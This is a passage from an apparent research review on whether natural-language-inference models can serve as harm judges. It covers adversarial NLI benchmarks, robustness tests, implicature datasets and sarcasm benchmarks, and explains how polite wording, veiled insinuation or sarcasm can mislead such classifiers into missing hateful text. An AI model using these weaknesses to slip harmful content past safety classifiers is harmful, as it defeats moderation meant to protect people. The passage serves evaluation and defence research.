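Repeating "true is true" five times is also much stranger than being polite. A courteous sentence is ordinary English and gives evidence of the writer's attitude, which can reasonably affect whether a text counts as hateful. All six models are older than BERT.

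Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial NLI*, later ran the same tests on RoBERTa, which scored 90.6% on ordinary MNLI pairs. It scored 88.0% with filler in the premise, 67.9% with filler in the hypothesis, and 61.9% with the "not" phrase. They had first tuned the model on each test's development set, which contained the same phrases, so the 88.0% may be too high. Even so, almost all of the remaining drop came from words added to the hypothesis, which the operator of a harm judge writes. Someone writing a harmful text can add words only to the premise.

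Verma and Agarwal (2024), in *Unpacking the Resilience of SNLI Contradiction Examples to Attacks*, found the same kind of weakness in a small version of ELECTRA, a later relative of BERT. Adding one random word before the hypothesis lowered the model's accuracy on entailment pairs from 90.2% to 71.2%, while accuracy on contradictions hardly changed. Words selected by an automated attack lowered accuracy on entailment pairs to 25.8%. A random word can make a sentence odd enough for neutral to be a defensible answer, so not all of the first drop is a failure. But entailment was the least stable of the three labels, and a judge must predict entailment to flag a text.

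### Examples written to beat the model

The tests so far each target one suspected weakness. Nie and colleagues looked for unanticipated weaknesses by paying crowd workers to make a model misclassify examples by any means they liked. Each worker received a short passage and a label, and wrote a hypothesis that fit the label. If the model predicted the label correctly, the worker tried again, up to five times in the first round and ten in later ones. If the model was wrong, two other people checked the label and a third settled any disagreement.

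After each round, the researchers trained a stronger model on the new examples. The model to beat in round 1 was BERT, and the passages came from Wikipedia. Rounds 2 and 3 used sets of RoBERTa models instead, and round 3 added passages from news, fiction, court and debate transcripts, and how-to guides. The models became harder to beat. Confirmed errors fell from 18.3% of the examples in round 1 to 8.6% in round 3, and the average number of attempts per passage rose from 3.4 to 6.4.

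The resulting dataset, Adversarial NLI, has 162,865 training examples and 3,200 test examples. The opposing model got every test example wrong. Random guessing would score 33%.

| Model and training data | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, SNLI and MNLI | 0.0% | 28.9% | 28.8% | 86.7% |
| BERT, plus round 1 | 44.2% | 32.6% | 29.3% | 86.3% |
| BERT, plus rounds 1 and 2 | 57.3% | 45.2% | 33.4% | 86.3% |
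| BERT, plus all three rounds | 57.2% | 49.0% | 46.1% | 85.6% |
| RoBERTa, SNLI and MNLI | 47.6% | 25.4% | 22.1% | 90.8% |
| RoBERTa, all data | 73.8% | 48.9% | 44.4% | 91.0% |
| RoBERTa, all data, hypothesis only | 49.7% | 46.3% | 42.8% | 60.2% |

BERT's zero in round 1 follows from how the test was built, as do RoBERTa's low scores in rounds 2 and 3, in part. But BERT was not the opponent in those later rounds and still scored below chance, so the workers had found problems that were not specific to one model. The last two rows show that RoBERTa gained less than three points from having the premise in rounds 2 and 3. It had learned to exploit the wording of the new hypotheses and could do little else on the hardest pairs.

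A linguist sorted 500 development examples from each round by the reasoning they required. On average, 58% required outside facts, and 23% involved what Nie and colleagues call tricky inferences, such as wordplay or working out what a writer intends. Recognising indirect harm often requires both. Other researchers have since tested how well a model trained on this data handles implied meaning.

Larger models did better on Adversarial NLI, but *Lost in Inference* (2024) reports that even the largest language models it tested did not exceed 70%. Those models are now two years old. Human disagreement also accounts for part of the error on NLI benchmarks. In the same paper, average accuracy on a sample of MNLI rose by more than five points when models were scored against the majority view of 100 annotators instead of the original label.

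### Hate speech detection and NLI in one study

Gabriel, Palangi and Choi (2022) studied both hate speech detection and NLI in *NaturalAdversaries*. Many automated attacks produce garbled text that no real user would write, so Gabriel and colleagues used a small language model to generate misleading examples that read naturally. They compared these with two established word-swapping attacks. Crowd workers checked the true labels of 150 examples from each method and rated how natural the text was.

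Their two versions misled the targeted hate speech classifier on 21% and 30% of the examples, and the NLI classifier on 27% and 31%. The better-known of the word-swapping attacks succeeded more often (69% and 57%), but raters found its text less natural. So both kinds of classifier can be misled without garbled input.

This is some evidence that hate speech detectors and NLI models are fragile to a similar degree. It doesn't show how an entailment judge would behave, because the hate speech detector in this experiment was an ordinary classifier trained on labelled tweets, and the NLI model never had to assess harm. Text rated as natural also isn't necessarily polite, because the raters considered whether an example was coherent, well formed and likely to have been written by a human, and a crude insult can be all three.

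### Changing a word without changing the reasoning

A model may score low on an adversarial test because it has not learned the task, or because the test contains harder or stranger sentences. In *MERGE*, Zgreabăn, Deoskar and Abzianidze (2025) tried to distinguish between these explanations with a deliberately easy test.

Zgreabăn and colleagues took pairs from SNLI and MNLI and replaced a word that occurs in both texts. For example, "A yellow dog is running in a field near a mountain" entails "A yellow dog is running outdoors". If "teenage" replaces "yellow" in both sentences, the first still entails the second for the same reason. Language models proposed the replacements, and the researchers kept only those that were the same part of speech as the original word and at least as probable in context. In a final check of 100 variants from each of three test sets, 100, 98 and 91 were good,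 and the reasoning was preserved in every case.

The models included several trained on Adversarial NLI, two language models with 8 and 9 billion parameters, and bart-large-mnli, which Goldzycher and Schneider used for their hate-speech judge. They were about as accurate on individual variants as on the original pairs. A weakness appeared when Zgreabăn and colleagues measured consistency, counting an original pair as correct only if the model got a set proportion of its variants right. Most models matched their original accuracy only when that proportion was about half, and the highest proportion at which any model did so was 58%. From 60% upwards, their scores were significantly lower than on the originals.

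An invented case shows how both results can hold. Suppose a model gets every variant right for 80 out of 100 pairs, and half the variants right for the other 20. Its average accuracy is 90%. If a pair counts as correct when at least 50% of its variants are right, the model scores 100%. If the threshold is 60%, it scores 80%. Its average accuracy is the same in both cases, but for a fifth of the pairs its answer depends on which word is used. The point at which the two scores meet doesn't show how many such pairs there are, so "about half" sounds worse than it is.

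For detecting harm across different tones, this kind of inconsistency is more relevant than a fall in average accuracy, because it means that a change of wording with no bearing on the answer can flip the verdict. MERGE also alters the text less than a polite rewrite would. It changes one word at a time and makes the same change in the premise and the hypothesis, so they still match. A polite rewrite of an insult changes many words in the premise and none in the hypothesis.

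### How far retraining carries over

Training a model on the examples it got wrong nearly always improves its score on more examples of the same kind. The results are much weaker on other kinds of examples, which are the ones that matter for an unfamiliar problem such as politeness.

McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 HANS-like pairs to the MNLI training set, an increase of about 8%. Most models then did very well on HANS. To test whether the models had just memorised the templates, the researchers withheld some sentence types from training and tested on those. BERT did well on sentences that begin with adverbs such as "certainly" or "probably". But it scored 0% on passive sentences that entail the hypothesis, probably because its training still included many passives that don't, so it seems to have replaced one shortcut with another. The retraining also helped on a separate set of comparisons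 between two things, greatly for short sentences and modestly for long ones.

Naik and colleagues retrained two models with the "not" phrase added to half of the training pairs. One became worse on ordinary pairs. The basic recurrent network recovered almost completely on the phrase it had practised, with its score rising from 51.4% to 68.9%, but it scored only 49.0% when the phrase was changed to "green is not red". It had learned to ignore one particular phrase, but not irrelevant phrases in general. Similarly, a judge trained to ignore one stock apology might do no better with a different one.

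Verma and Agarwal restored their model's accuracy on entailment pairs to 90.1% by retraining on 6,000 examples, half of them altered. But they tested the retrained model only on words from the same attack.

BERT shows the same limit on a larger scale in the Adversarial NLI table, where it improved markedly on each round only after training on examples from that round. Training on round 1 raised its round 1 score from 0 to 44.2%, but added only 3.7 points in round 2 and 0.5 in round 3. Nie and colleagues suggest that their data also helps with Naik's tests. RoBERTa's scores did rise on numerical reasoning, from 62.1% to 80.6%, and on antonyms, but they moved by half a point or less when the hypothesis contained filler. Gabriel and colleagues also saw little carry-over to other tests. After training on 150 of their natural examples, the hate speech classifier's best gain on HateCheck was 1.7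 points, to 56.7, and the NLI classifier's score on the hard part of SNLI did not change.

*VAULT* (Kazoom, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) automates the search for hard examples. One language model writes new hypotheses for SNLI premises, and the system keeps those that the target model, RoBERTa-base trained on SNLI, gets wrong. Three other language models check the labels, and an example goes into the training set only if all three agree. Each of two ways of choosing prompts produced about 30,000 candidates, of which roughly 6,000 to 6,600 remained after filtering.

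| Test set | Before | After VAULT |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 88.5% | 92.6% |
| Adversarial NLI | 75.0% | 81.0% |
| MNLI | 54.7% | 72.0% |

The new examples all come from SNLI premises, so the gains on the other two test sets seem to show retraining carrying over to other data, which earlier retraining failed to do. But the starting scores are hard to believe. Nie and colleagues' larger RoBERTa, trained on both SNLI and MNLI, scored 31.1% on Adversarial NLI and 90.8% on MNLI. The VAULT baseline is a smaller model with less training data, yet it scores far higher on Adversarial NLI, the harder set, and far lower on MNLI. Until someone explains the difference, only the 4.1-point gain on SNLI is safe to rely on, and SNLI is the kind of text the model was already trained on.

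Another approach is to change the training method instead of the data. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) starts with a version of ELECTRA that receives only the hypothesis. Product-of-experts training combines the predictions of such a model with those of the main model, so that the main model gains little from clues in the hypothesis alone. This targets a shortcut that can't distinguish polite texts from rude ones anyway when the hypothesis is the same for both.

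### From surface features to tone

None of these experiments varies politeness, so any conclusion about tone is an inference, and its strength depends on how polite wording changes the text.

The premise-filler test is the best evidence on insults that are left intact but surrounded by polite wording. It suggests that older models would have missed a fair amount of this harm, and that a model like RoBERTa would miss little more than usual, unless its improvement came entirely from training on the test phrase. Naik's experiment with a second phrase raises the concern that it might have. The HANS results instead suggest that models would detect the insult, since a model that accepts any statement contained in its premise will tend to accept that the insult is there.

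The tests provide much less evidence about cases where courteous words replace hostile ones. Each test leaves the words that decide the answer in place, changes them together with the correct label, or changes them equally in both texts. A courteous rewrite of an insult removes the words that would normally identify it, while the correct label and the hypothesis stay the same. Models might fail on such rewrites because of how they learn shortcuts. MNLI contained about eight pairs that supported the overlap rule for each one that broke it, and that was enough for four different models to adopt the rule. If hateful text in a model's training data is hostile in tone about as reliably, training does as little to teach the model to recognise hate without the hostility. But none of these studies measured that proportion, and an entailment model probably learns more about hate speech from the vast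 general text it was first trained on than from MNLI. That text includes a good deal of polite prejudice, along with people objecting to it.

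## Meaning that is implied and not stated

Suppose someone asks, "Could you lend me your car on Saturday?" and the owner replies, "I've promised to drive my mother to the coast." The reply is a polite refusal, although the owner never says no. The person asking works this out because the trip needs the car and the owner would otherwise have little reason to mention the trip.

The philosopher H. P. Grice called a conclusion of this kind an implicature, which is something a speaker suggests but does not literally say. A speaker can take an implicature back without contradiction, as in "I've promised to drive my mother to the coast, but we're going in hers, so yes". Some implicatures come with a particular word, as "some" usually suggests "not all". Others depend on the situation. *Entertain, then Cancel* (Kou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "I wore gloves", which implies "no"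 when it answers "Did you leave fingerprints?"

This is a problem for NLI because SNLI and MNLI count a sentence as entailed only if it is definitely true. The speaker might still lend the car, so a strict reader could label "The speaker won't lend the car" neutral.

### Why polite speech is often indirect

The linguists Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson explained much of politeness by "face", roughly a person's wish for respect and freedom from imposition. Requests, refusals and criticism all threaten it. According to the summary in *CEI* (2026), a benchmark of pragmatic reasoning, speakers manage this threat with indirect speech, and are more indirect when the threat is serious or the other person has more power. *CEI* also mentions Steven Pinker's argument that indirect speech gives the speaker plausible deniability. Both motives fit polite prejudice. For example, a neighbour who mentions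 starting to lock up a bicycle when a family moved in can claim that the remark was only about bicycles.

Some indirect speech requires little inference. *Read the Room, Read the Image* (2026) describes a three-level scale from cross-cultural research. "Close the window" is direct. "Could you close the window?" is indirect by convention, and its wording is a familiar way to make a request. "It's chilly in here" has no such wording, so the listener has to infer the request from the situation. A model could learn the conventional forms as fixed phrases, but not the last kind.

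Conventions also differ between cultures. *VakyArth* (2026), a benchmark for Indian languages, includes a Malayalam example in which a young relative at a wedding accepts money while saying that it wasn't necessary. The protest is customary, but the models tested interpreted it as a real rejection.

Chatbots may be more direct than people. People soften refusals with apologies, hedges, explanations and alternatives, but *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) reports that 90% of language models' refusals were explicit and that none contained a hedge. If chatbots' other replies are similarly direct, a classifier would have to handle less indirect language in chatbot output than in human posts.

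### Explicit and implied entailment

Havaldar, Alvari and colleagues (2025), in *Entailed Between the Lines*, split the entailment label into explicit and implied entailment. An explicit entailment follows directly from the words and grammar of the premise, including synonyms and pronouns. An implied entailment requires a further step, such as reasoning logically, using world knowledge, understanding how conversation works or interpreting a figure of speech.

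In one example, a cashier asks Alex whether he has brought a bag, and Alex grumbles at himself for forgetting and says he needs to buy one. "Alex needs to purchase a bag for his groceries" is an explicit entailment of this exchange, and "The grocery store does not provide free bags" is an implied one. This definition is broader than Grice's because it covers conclusions that nobody intended to suggest. The premise must still support the conclusion, and a conclusion that is merely possible is labelled neutral.

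Havaldar and colleagues built a dataset of 40,000 pairs, called INLI, as follows:

1. They selected 10,000 examples from four datasets in which other researchers had already recorded an implied meaning. LUDWIG and Circa contain indirect answers to questions. NormBank and Social Chemistry contain social situations and the norms that apply to them.
2. Google's Gemini-Pro turned each example into a premise and an implied entailment. In one premise, Diane invites Sophie to a party and Sophie replies "I am too tired." The implied entailment is that Sophie would prefer not to go.
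3. Gemini-Pro then altered the implied entailment to make three more hypotheses: an explicit entailment ("Sophie claims to be too tired"), a neutral statement (the party will be outside) and a contradiction (Sophie is excited to go).
4. Gemini-Pro paraphrased most of the hypotheses, to remove habits of wording that might give away the label.

Half of the pairs come from conversations and half from social situations. To check the labels, the six authors annotated a sample of 200 pairs, with three of them judging each pair. At least two of the three agreed with the dataset's label for 93.5% of the pairs and 94% of the implied entailments. Chance-corrected agreement among the annotators was 0.71. The annotators were all NLI experts who had discussed practice examples, so ordinary readers might agree less.

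A model can still often predict the label from the hypothesis alone. A model given only the hypotheses labelled 59.5% of INLI correctly, and 68.4% of the implied entailments, while guessing among four labels would give 25%. Havaldar and colleagues consider this acceptable because other NLI datasets have similar scores. But those datasets have the same weakness that Gururangan and colleagues found in SNLI and MNLI, so the comparison isn't very reassuring.

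### What standard training misses

Havaldar and colleagues wanted to find out what models learn about implication from ordinary NLI data. They trained copies of T5-XXL, the largest model in Google's T5 family, on four existing datasets, including WANLI, which crowd workers and a language model created together. They tested each copy on INLI's entailments.

| Training data | Implied share of the dataset's entailments | Implied entailments recognised | Explicit entailments recognised |
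|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 9.3% | 50.0% | 94.3% |
| MNLI | 3.7% | 52.8% | 96.5% |
| WANLI | 5.5% | 52.5% | 90.5% |
| Adversarial NLI | 15.7% | 71.4% | 98.3% |

Three of the four models missed about half of the implied entailments but recognised more than nine in ten explicit ones. Choosing among the three labels at random would score 33%, so the models did better than random guessing, to which Havaldar and colleagues compare them. It's also possible that the models reliably recognise the easier half of the implied entailments.

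The likely explanation is that a model learns what counts as entailment from its training examples. If nearly every entailed sentence restates part of the premise, the model learns to look for restatement. Adversarial NLI paid people to find examples that models got wrong. It contains more implied entailments, and training on it gave the best result.

However, that pattern depends on a single dataset, Adversarial NLI. Among the other three, SNLI has the largest implied share and the lowest score. Adversarial NLI also differs from them in other ways, such as having longer premises. And because this test contains only entailments, a model that answered "entailment" more often in general would score higher in both columns, as the Adversarial NLI model did.

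The implied shares are also estimates, because they come from a classifier that Havaldar and colleagues trained on INLI and applied to the other datasets. Two authors checked 80 of its labels and agreed with 92.0% of them overall and 88.9% of those for MNLI. Because implied entailments are so rare, modest errors can change their share a lot. If a tenth of the MNLI entailments that the classifier called explicit were really implied, the true share would be about 13% rather than 3.7%.

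Another possible cause is that standard training teaches models to reject implied conclusions. Gururangan and colleagues found that workers on SNLI and MNLI often made a hypothesis neutral by adding a cause or a purpose. Many implied entailments also state causes, motives or feelings. For example, Havaldar and colleagues describe Kim, who reads some reviews and then has to "go stuff himself with cheesecake". A reader concludes that Kim found the reviews unpleasant, but a model could label that conclusion neutral because it resembles the details that workers added in MNLI.

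### Indirect answers

An earlier test of an MNLI model on indirect speech supports this explanation. *I'd rather just go to bed* (Louis, Roth and Radlinski, 2020) introduces Circa, a dataset of 34,268 indirect answers to yes/no questions. Crowd workers wrote the questions for ten everyday situations, such as talking to a friend about food or meeting a new neighbour. Other workers answered them without using "yes", "no" or similar words, and five more people judged what each answer meant.

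Louis and colleagues used a BERT model trained on MNLI to interpret answers to yes/no questions. They turned each question into a statement, so that "Do you like Italian food?" became "I like Italian food", and used the answer as the premise and the statement as the hypothesis. They counted entailment as yes, contradiction as no and neutral as "in the middle". The model was right 28.9% of the time, while always answering yes would have scored 49.3%.

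The published scores for the separate answers imply that the model labelled roughly two thirds of the pairs neutral, although only about 3% of the answers really were in the middle. So the model usually treated an indirect answer as meaning neither yes nor no. The method had other faults, but they are too small to account for most of the errors. Only 38 of 50 rewritten questions were fully correct in a manual check, and the model had no way to answer "yes, on some conditions", which was right for about 8% of the pairs.

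A harm judge that counts neutral as a pass would miss veiled insults if its model treated them in the same way.

Training on Circa itself raised accuracy to 88.2%. A BERT model trained on Circa but not on MNLI reached 87.8%, which is not significantly different, so the earlier NLI training added almost nothing. On situations left out of training, the better model averaged 87.1%, with a low of 81.9%. It therefore generalised well to new topics, at least when the task was still to interpret a short answer to a yes/no question.

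A model that received only the answers, without the questions, scored 81.7%, because phrases such as "I would love to" are almost as clear as "yes". It failed when the meaning depended on the question. "I have plenty of energy" sounds positive, but it means no in reply to "Do you need a nap?" A judge that checks a chatbot's reply without the user's message could make the same mistake.

### Implications carried by particular words

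Entailment models do better on some implications that depend on a single word. For *Are Natural Language Inference Models IMPPRESsive?*, Jeretič, Warstadt and colleagues (2020) generated more than 25,000 sentence pairs from templates. Some pairs test whether a model infers from "Jo ate some of the cake" that Jo didn't eat all of it. A literal reader would label that conclusion neutral, and a reader who accepts the implicature would label it entailment.

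On the pairs with "some" and "all", BERT trained on MNLI gave the answer that fits the implicature 55% of the time, the literal answer 36% of the time, and neither in the remaining cases. This was better than its training would suggest, since three experts examined 200 MNLI pairs and at least two of them agreed on an implicature in only three pairs. Their review is also evidence, independent of any classifier, that MNLI contains few clear examples. Jeretič and colleagues suggest that BERT learned the implicature during pretraining on general text.

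BERT did worse with other words. It treated "or" and "and" as synonyms, and did the same with "good" and "excellent". A model that can't distinguish "good" from "excellent" can't recognise faint praise, which is a common form of polite insult.

The same researchers tested presuppositions, which are facts that a speaker takes for granted. "Jo's cat yawned" presupposes that Jo has a cat, and so do "Jo's cat didn't yawn" and "Did Jo's cat yawn?" BERT always accepted presuppositions of ownership like this one, and those that come from the word "only". It almost never accepted presuppositions about number, such as that exactly two flowers bloomed, which "Both flowers that bloomed died" presupposes. When BERT accepted a presupposition, it usually still accepted it when the sentence became a question or a denial.

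A kind sentence can presuppose an accusation. "Your brother's criminal record won't affect our decision in the slightest" is a reassurance, but it takes the criminal record for granted. BERT's results suggest that an entailment model would label the hypothesis "Your brother has a criminal record" as entailed, but they don't show that it would do the same for "That contains an insult".

Models can also infer more than a sentence implies. *Let's CONFER* (Azin, Dumitrescu and colleagues, 2025) tested MNLI versions of RoBERTa and DeBERTa on conditional sentences. "If John flies to Toronto, his sister will pick him up at the airport" suggests that John has a sister, but "If Guy has a daughter, he'll bring his daughter to the party" leaves open whether Guy has one. RoBERTa's "entailment" labels were correct only 50% of the time, and DeBERTa's 45%. Further training on IMPPRES or another presupposition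 dataset transferred poorly to these sentences and often made the results worse. A harm classifier with this weakness would sometimes attribute assumptions to writers who hadn't made them.

### Training on implied entailments

After training on INLI, T5-XXL labelled 92.4% of the test pairs correctly, and 88.5% of the implied entailments. Even T5-Small, the smallest model in the family, scored 81.3%. Large language models given eight examples in the prompt did worse. The best of them, Gemini-Pro, scored 77.0% overall and 62.8% on implied entailments, and GPT-4o scored 74.9% and 60.8%.

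Havaldar and colleagues ran those prompted models in August 2024, and current models are much stronger. The test was also stricter than necessary for a harm judge, which only has to recognise that the conclusion follows. It counted an answer as wrong if the model labelled an implied entailment as explicit.

A second experiment removed that distinction. T5-XXL trained on all four standard datasets scored 77.8% on a three-label version of INLI, and brief further training on INLI raised this to 90.9%. Its scores on the standard datasets hardly changed. For instance, they fell by 1.3 points on SNLI and 0.2 on MNLI, and rose by 0.9 on Adversarial NLI. This is encouraging because a model that had merely learned to answer "entailment" more often would have made many more errors on those datasets.

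To test whether the training carried over, Havaldar and colleagues left out parts of INLI.

| Trained on | Accuracy on the same part | Tested on | Accuracy on the new part |
|---|---|---|---|
| NormBank | 91.7% | Social Chemistry | 79.5% |
| Social Chemistry | 91.3% | NormBank | 85.0% |
| Both conversation sets | 96.5% | Both situation sets | 69.5% |
| Both situation sets | 91.3% | Both conversation sets | 79.6% |
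| All except Social Chemistry | 94.5% | Social Chemistry | 80.4% |
| All except NormBank | 94.2% | NormBank | 85.1% |

The models clearly learned something general, but their accuracy fell by 6 to 27 points on new material. It fell most when a model trained only on conversations was tested on social situations. More varied training data helped little. Adding the conversation data to NormBank raised accuracy on Social Chemistry by 0.9 points, and adding it to Social Chemistry raised accuracy on NormBank by 0.1 points.

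Gemini-Pro wrote all the parts, including the new ones, by much the same procedure, so the new parts resembled the training data more than real posts and chatbot replies would. An operator who wants a judge to recognise veiled insults would therefore probably need examples of veiled insults, and could not rely on a model trained on party invitations.

### Current language models

*Implicature in Interaction* (2025) reports that some leading language models approach human performance on selected tests of implicature, while smaller models often interpret text literally. Results from 2026 suggest that performance depends heavily on the type of test.

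*Evaluating Communicative Belief Updates in Large Language Models* (Spinoso-Di Piano, Dankers and colleagues, 2026) compared invented dialogues with real telephone conversations. In one call, a speaker says "We're close to the golf course", which suggests that the family plays golf near home. The models had to classify the suggested belief as true or false.

| | Invented dialogues (144) | Real conversations (50) |
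|---|---|---|
| People | 91% | 78% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 81% | 44% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 77% | 60% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 71% | 70% |
| Qwen 3 4B | 59% | 78% |

The right answer was always "true", so a model that tended to say "true" would score well without understanding the conversations. Gemma accepted 92% of the beliefs from the real conversations even without seeing the conversations. The two small models' higher scores therefore do not show that they understand conversation better than GPT-5.4. GPT-5.4's low score may also partly reflect caution, because the human participants rated how likely each belief was on a seven-point scale, which is an easier standard to meet than declaring it true.

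*DRInQ* (Arai and Ren, 2026) avoided this problem by giving models five possible meanings to choose from. Each item combines a question with a situation. For example, a timid house guest asks a host beside an open window, "Don't you feel cold?", and means "Please close the window." On 400 difficult items, people averaged 88%, while the best model (OpenAI's o3) scored 67% and GPT-5 62%. Arai and Ren chose these items partly because models and people had disagreed on them, so the gap would probably be smaller on typical questions.

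Some of the errors involved reading an accusation into a harmless remark. In one item, an older sibling asks a younger one, who is struggling with heavy groceries, "Do you need me to carry some of your shopping?" People understood this as an offer of help, but a model chose the interpretation "You clearly can't handle that by yourself." Arai and Ren don't say how common such errors were, but a safety judge that made them would flag kind remarks as contemptuous.

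More reasoning helps models with some implicatures but not others. Kou and colleagues varied only how much each model reasoned before answering. More reasoning made 30 of 40 open models interpret "some", "or" or both more literally, and it had the same effect on GPT-5. But it raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy on Circa by 17.5 points, and none of the 14 models in that part of the study became significantly worse. A veiled insult usually depends on the situation, as Circa's answers do, so a language model that reasons first may be better at recognising it. An entailment classifier produces its scores in a single step, without reasoning first.

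The same study also shows how much the wording of the question matters. Kou and colleagues asked some models the standard NLI question, whether the second sentence must be true if the first is. With this wording, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.8 accepted the implicatures of "some" and "or" between 0 and 9% of the time. These models can surely identify what people usually mean by "some", but the word "must" excludes meanings that are only implied. An LLM judge may therefore catch more veiled harm if the operator asks what the writer wants readers to believe instead of what strictly follows from the text.

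### From everyday implications to harm

The test items are about dinner plans, pets, kidney donations and food fights. None of the studies measured how often a model misses a harmful reply, so the 50% figure for implied entailments isn't an estimate of missed harm. A judge could do better than that if hateful insinuations tend to follow familiar patterns, or worse if their writers try to avoid detection.

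INLI comes closer to moral judgement than SNLI or MNLI. Half of it concerns social norms, and one implied entailment is that diners were "shocked by the inappropriate food fight". But that example's premise explicitly describes people throwing mashed potatoes. In a polite insult, the bad behaviour is writing the text itself, which the text doesn't describe.

Training on INLI is unlikely to help with the chest-pain advice, because that advice is explicit. Havaldar and colleagues also warn that their dataset may transfer poorly to specialised text, including medical text.

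For the remark about the bicycle, the judge has to infer that the writer suspects the new family of theft, and then classify that suspicion as an attack on them. INLI provides training for the first step. A hypothesis such as "The writer thinks the family might steal" would use that training much more directly than "That contains hate speech". But to write it, an operator would have to anticipate the accusation, which is hard to do for every insult a judge might be given.

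## Sarcasm and irony

An implied meaning usually adds to the literal one. The car owner who mentions a trip to the coast really has promised to drive there, and is also refusing to lend the car. Irony instead replaces the literal meaning, usually with its opposite, and sarcasm is roughly irony used to mock or criticise. For example, a writer who says "Oh good, another woman driver. I feel safer already" does not feel safer. Researchers disagree about the boundary between irony and sarcasm, and many datasets use the two words interchangeably.

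This is a problem for an NLI model because it treats the premise as true. If the writer really feels safer, the hypothesis "The writer thinks women drive badly" is probably false, so a model that reads literally may label it a contradiction. For a harm judge, a contradiction label is worse than a neutral one, because no rule described so far will flag a text whose contradiction score is higher than its entailment score.

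People often use sarcasm to complain or criticise while appearing less rude or unfair, according to research cited by Metin and Keküllüoğlu (2026) in *SarcasTraps*.

### When the cue is outside the text

The exaggeration in the remark about the woman driver reveals the sarcasm, but other sarcastic remarks contain no such clue. Oprea and Magdy (2019), in *iSarcasm*, asked Twitter users for sarcastic tweets they had written and an explanation of each. One tweet thanked an author for "being so entertaining at the Edinburgh signings". It reads like a compliment, but the user who posted it explained that the author had berated them over their travel plans in front of a large audience.

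The dataset has 777 sarcastic tweets and 3,707 non-sarcastic ones, labelled by the people who wrote them. When three outside readers judged each tweet, their majority view matched the writers' labels with an F-score of only 0.616. The best detection model of the time scored 0.364, although such models had reached 0.874 on earlier datasets. Those datasets took their labels from hashtags such as #sarcasm or from outside readers, and both methods favour sarcasm that is easy to spot.

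A judge that checks one text at a time has no information about what happened at the book signing. Most readers don't either, so some of the sarcasm it misses may do little harm in public. But the person a remark is aimed at can still recognise sarcasm that strangers take for a compliment.

### Ironic messages as NLI pairs

*Figurative Language in Recognizing Textual Entailment* (Chakrabarty, Ghosh and colleagues, 2021) tests whether models trained on MNLI can handle similes, metaphors and irony. It tests irony in two ways.

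The tests of ironic meaning use an ironic message as the premise and the writer's intended meaning as the hypothesis. The pairs came from two existing datasets. In one, readers wrote what they thought 4,762 ironic messages meant. In the other, annotators rephrased ironic tweets without the irony, and Chakrabarty and colleagues labelled 2,000 of those pairs themselves.

In the test of ironic intent, each premise is "[Name] tweeted that" followed by a tweet, and the hypothesis is "[Name] was ironic". Slightly under half of the 4,601 tweets were ironic.

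| Test | Always answering "not entailed" | RoBERTa-large | InferSent | Bag of words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ironic meaning, readers' interpretations | 100% | 94.8% | 71.6% | 86.4% |
| Ironic meaning, annotators' rephrasings | 93.4% | 93.4% | 68.8% | 71.5% |
| Ironic intent | 51.9% | 52.8% | 11.7% | 61.7% |

The first column shows why RoBERTa appears to understand irony very well but seems unable to tell when someone is being ironic. Every pair in the first dataset has the label "not entailed", so a program that always gave that answer would score 100%, and RoBERTa did worse. In the second dataset, 1,867 of the 2,000 pairs have that label, and RoBERTa got about one more pair right than the same program would have.

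The test of ironic intent is better balanced and closer to harm detection, because "[Name] was ironic" describes the text itself, as "That contains hate speech" does. RoBERTa was barely more accurate than always giving the same answer, and a simple model that ignores word order did better. InferSent was so far below chance that the reverse of its answers would have been right 88.3% of the time. Chakrabarty and colleagues suggest that the template may be too different from the MNLI training data. Small changes in a hypothesis can greatly alter a model's accuracy, so another wording might have produced quite different scores.

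### Why a literal reading counts as correct

The larger problem with the tests of ironic meaning is that their labels can count the ironic reading as wrong. One premise is "Gotta read 70ish+ pages today #great #mysundayfunday #thisshouldbefun", and the hypothesis is "I have to read 70ish+ pages today. This is bad." The dataset labels this pair "not entailed".

The pair is labelled "not entailed", which is correct only if the tweet is taken literally, to mean that the writer is looking forward to the reading. A reader who recognises the sarcasm would conclude that the writer is dreading it, answer that the tweet entails "This is bad", and so be marked wrong. RoBERTa gave that answer, and the paper lists the pair among the model's errors.

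A harm judge needs the non-literal reading. If the tweet had been a sarcastic insult and the hypothesis had stated the insult, a classifier relying on the literal meaning would have failed to flag it.

The irony labels are defensible if entailment covers only the literal content of a text, but the same paper labels similes and metaphors by their intended meaning. For example, it treats "is like a green moon" as entailing "is unprecedented", although nothing in the literal words means that.

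Reversing the labels of the first dataset gives a rough idea of how much this matters. RoBERTa labelled 5.2% of the pairs "entailed", so its score would fall from 94.8% to 5.2%. The lower score doesn't estimate how often an entailment judge would catch sarcastic abuse, because the dataset's hypotheses make a literal reading unusually likely. Most of them negate a word of the message or replace it with its opposite, as in "is great" and "is not great". A hypothesis such as "That contains hate speech" contradicts a sarcastic post less directly.

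### What RoBERTa got wrong

RoBERTa did well, by the dataset's standard, when the hypothesis contained a negation or an opposite, such as "disgusting" for "flattering". Chakrabarty and colleagues note that it might have chosen the right label from these words alone, without understanding irony.

Most of its errors involved less direct rephrasing:

- Rhetorical questions. "nice having finals on birthday?" means that the writer does not like having finals then.
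- Conclusions that require knowledge of the world. A message about making $174 in a month and buying a yacht means "I don't make much money".
- Unspoken wishes. "glad you related the news" means that the writer wishes they had heard it sooner.

RoBERTa also often failed when the message contained a sign of irony, such as the exaggerated spelling in "dancing in heels is grrrrreat".

These examples may not show that RoBERTa misses subtle irony. Every pair in the dataset of readers' interpretations is labelled "not entailed", so the model can only be wrong by answering "entailed", which is the answer a reader who understood the irony would give. Overlooking the contradiction would not have been enough to cause an error, because "neutral" also counts as "not entailed".

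RoBERTa could have reached the intended meaning in these cases from the facts in the message, without recognising the sarcasm. An income of $174 a month is low whether or not the writer is joking about a yacht. Relying on the facts would help a harm judge only with sarcastic posts that state the relevant ones.

### FLUTE

A later dataset, presented by Chakrabarty, Saakyan and colleagues (2022), in *FLUTE*, was meant to be harder to solve with simple word cues. It also contains an explanation for each label, which makes it possible to check whether a model has a good reason for its answer. The researchers built the sarcasm pairs as follows:

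1. They took sentences about unpleasant situations, such as "My next door neighbors are always arguing in our shared hallway", from a collection of conversations about emotions.
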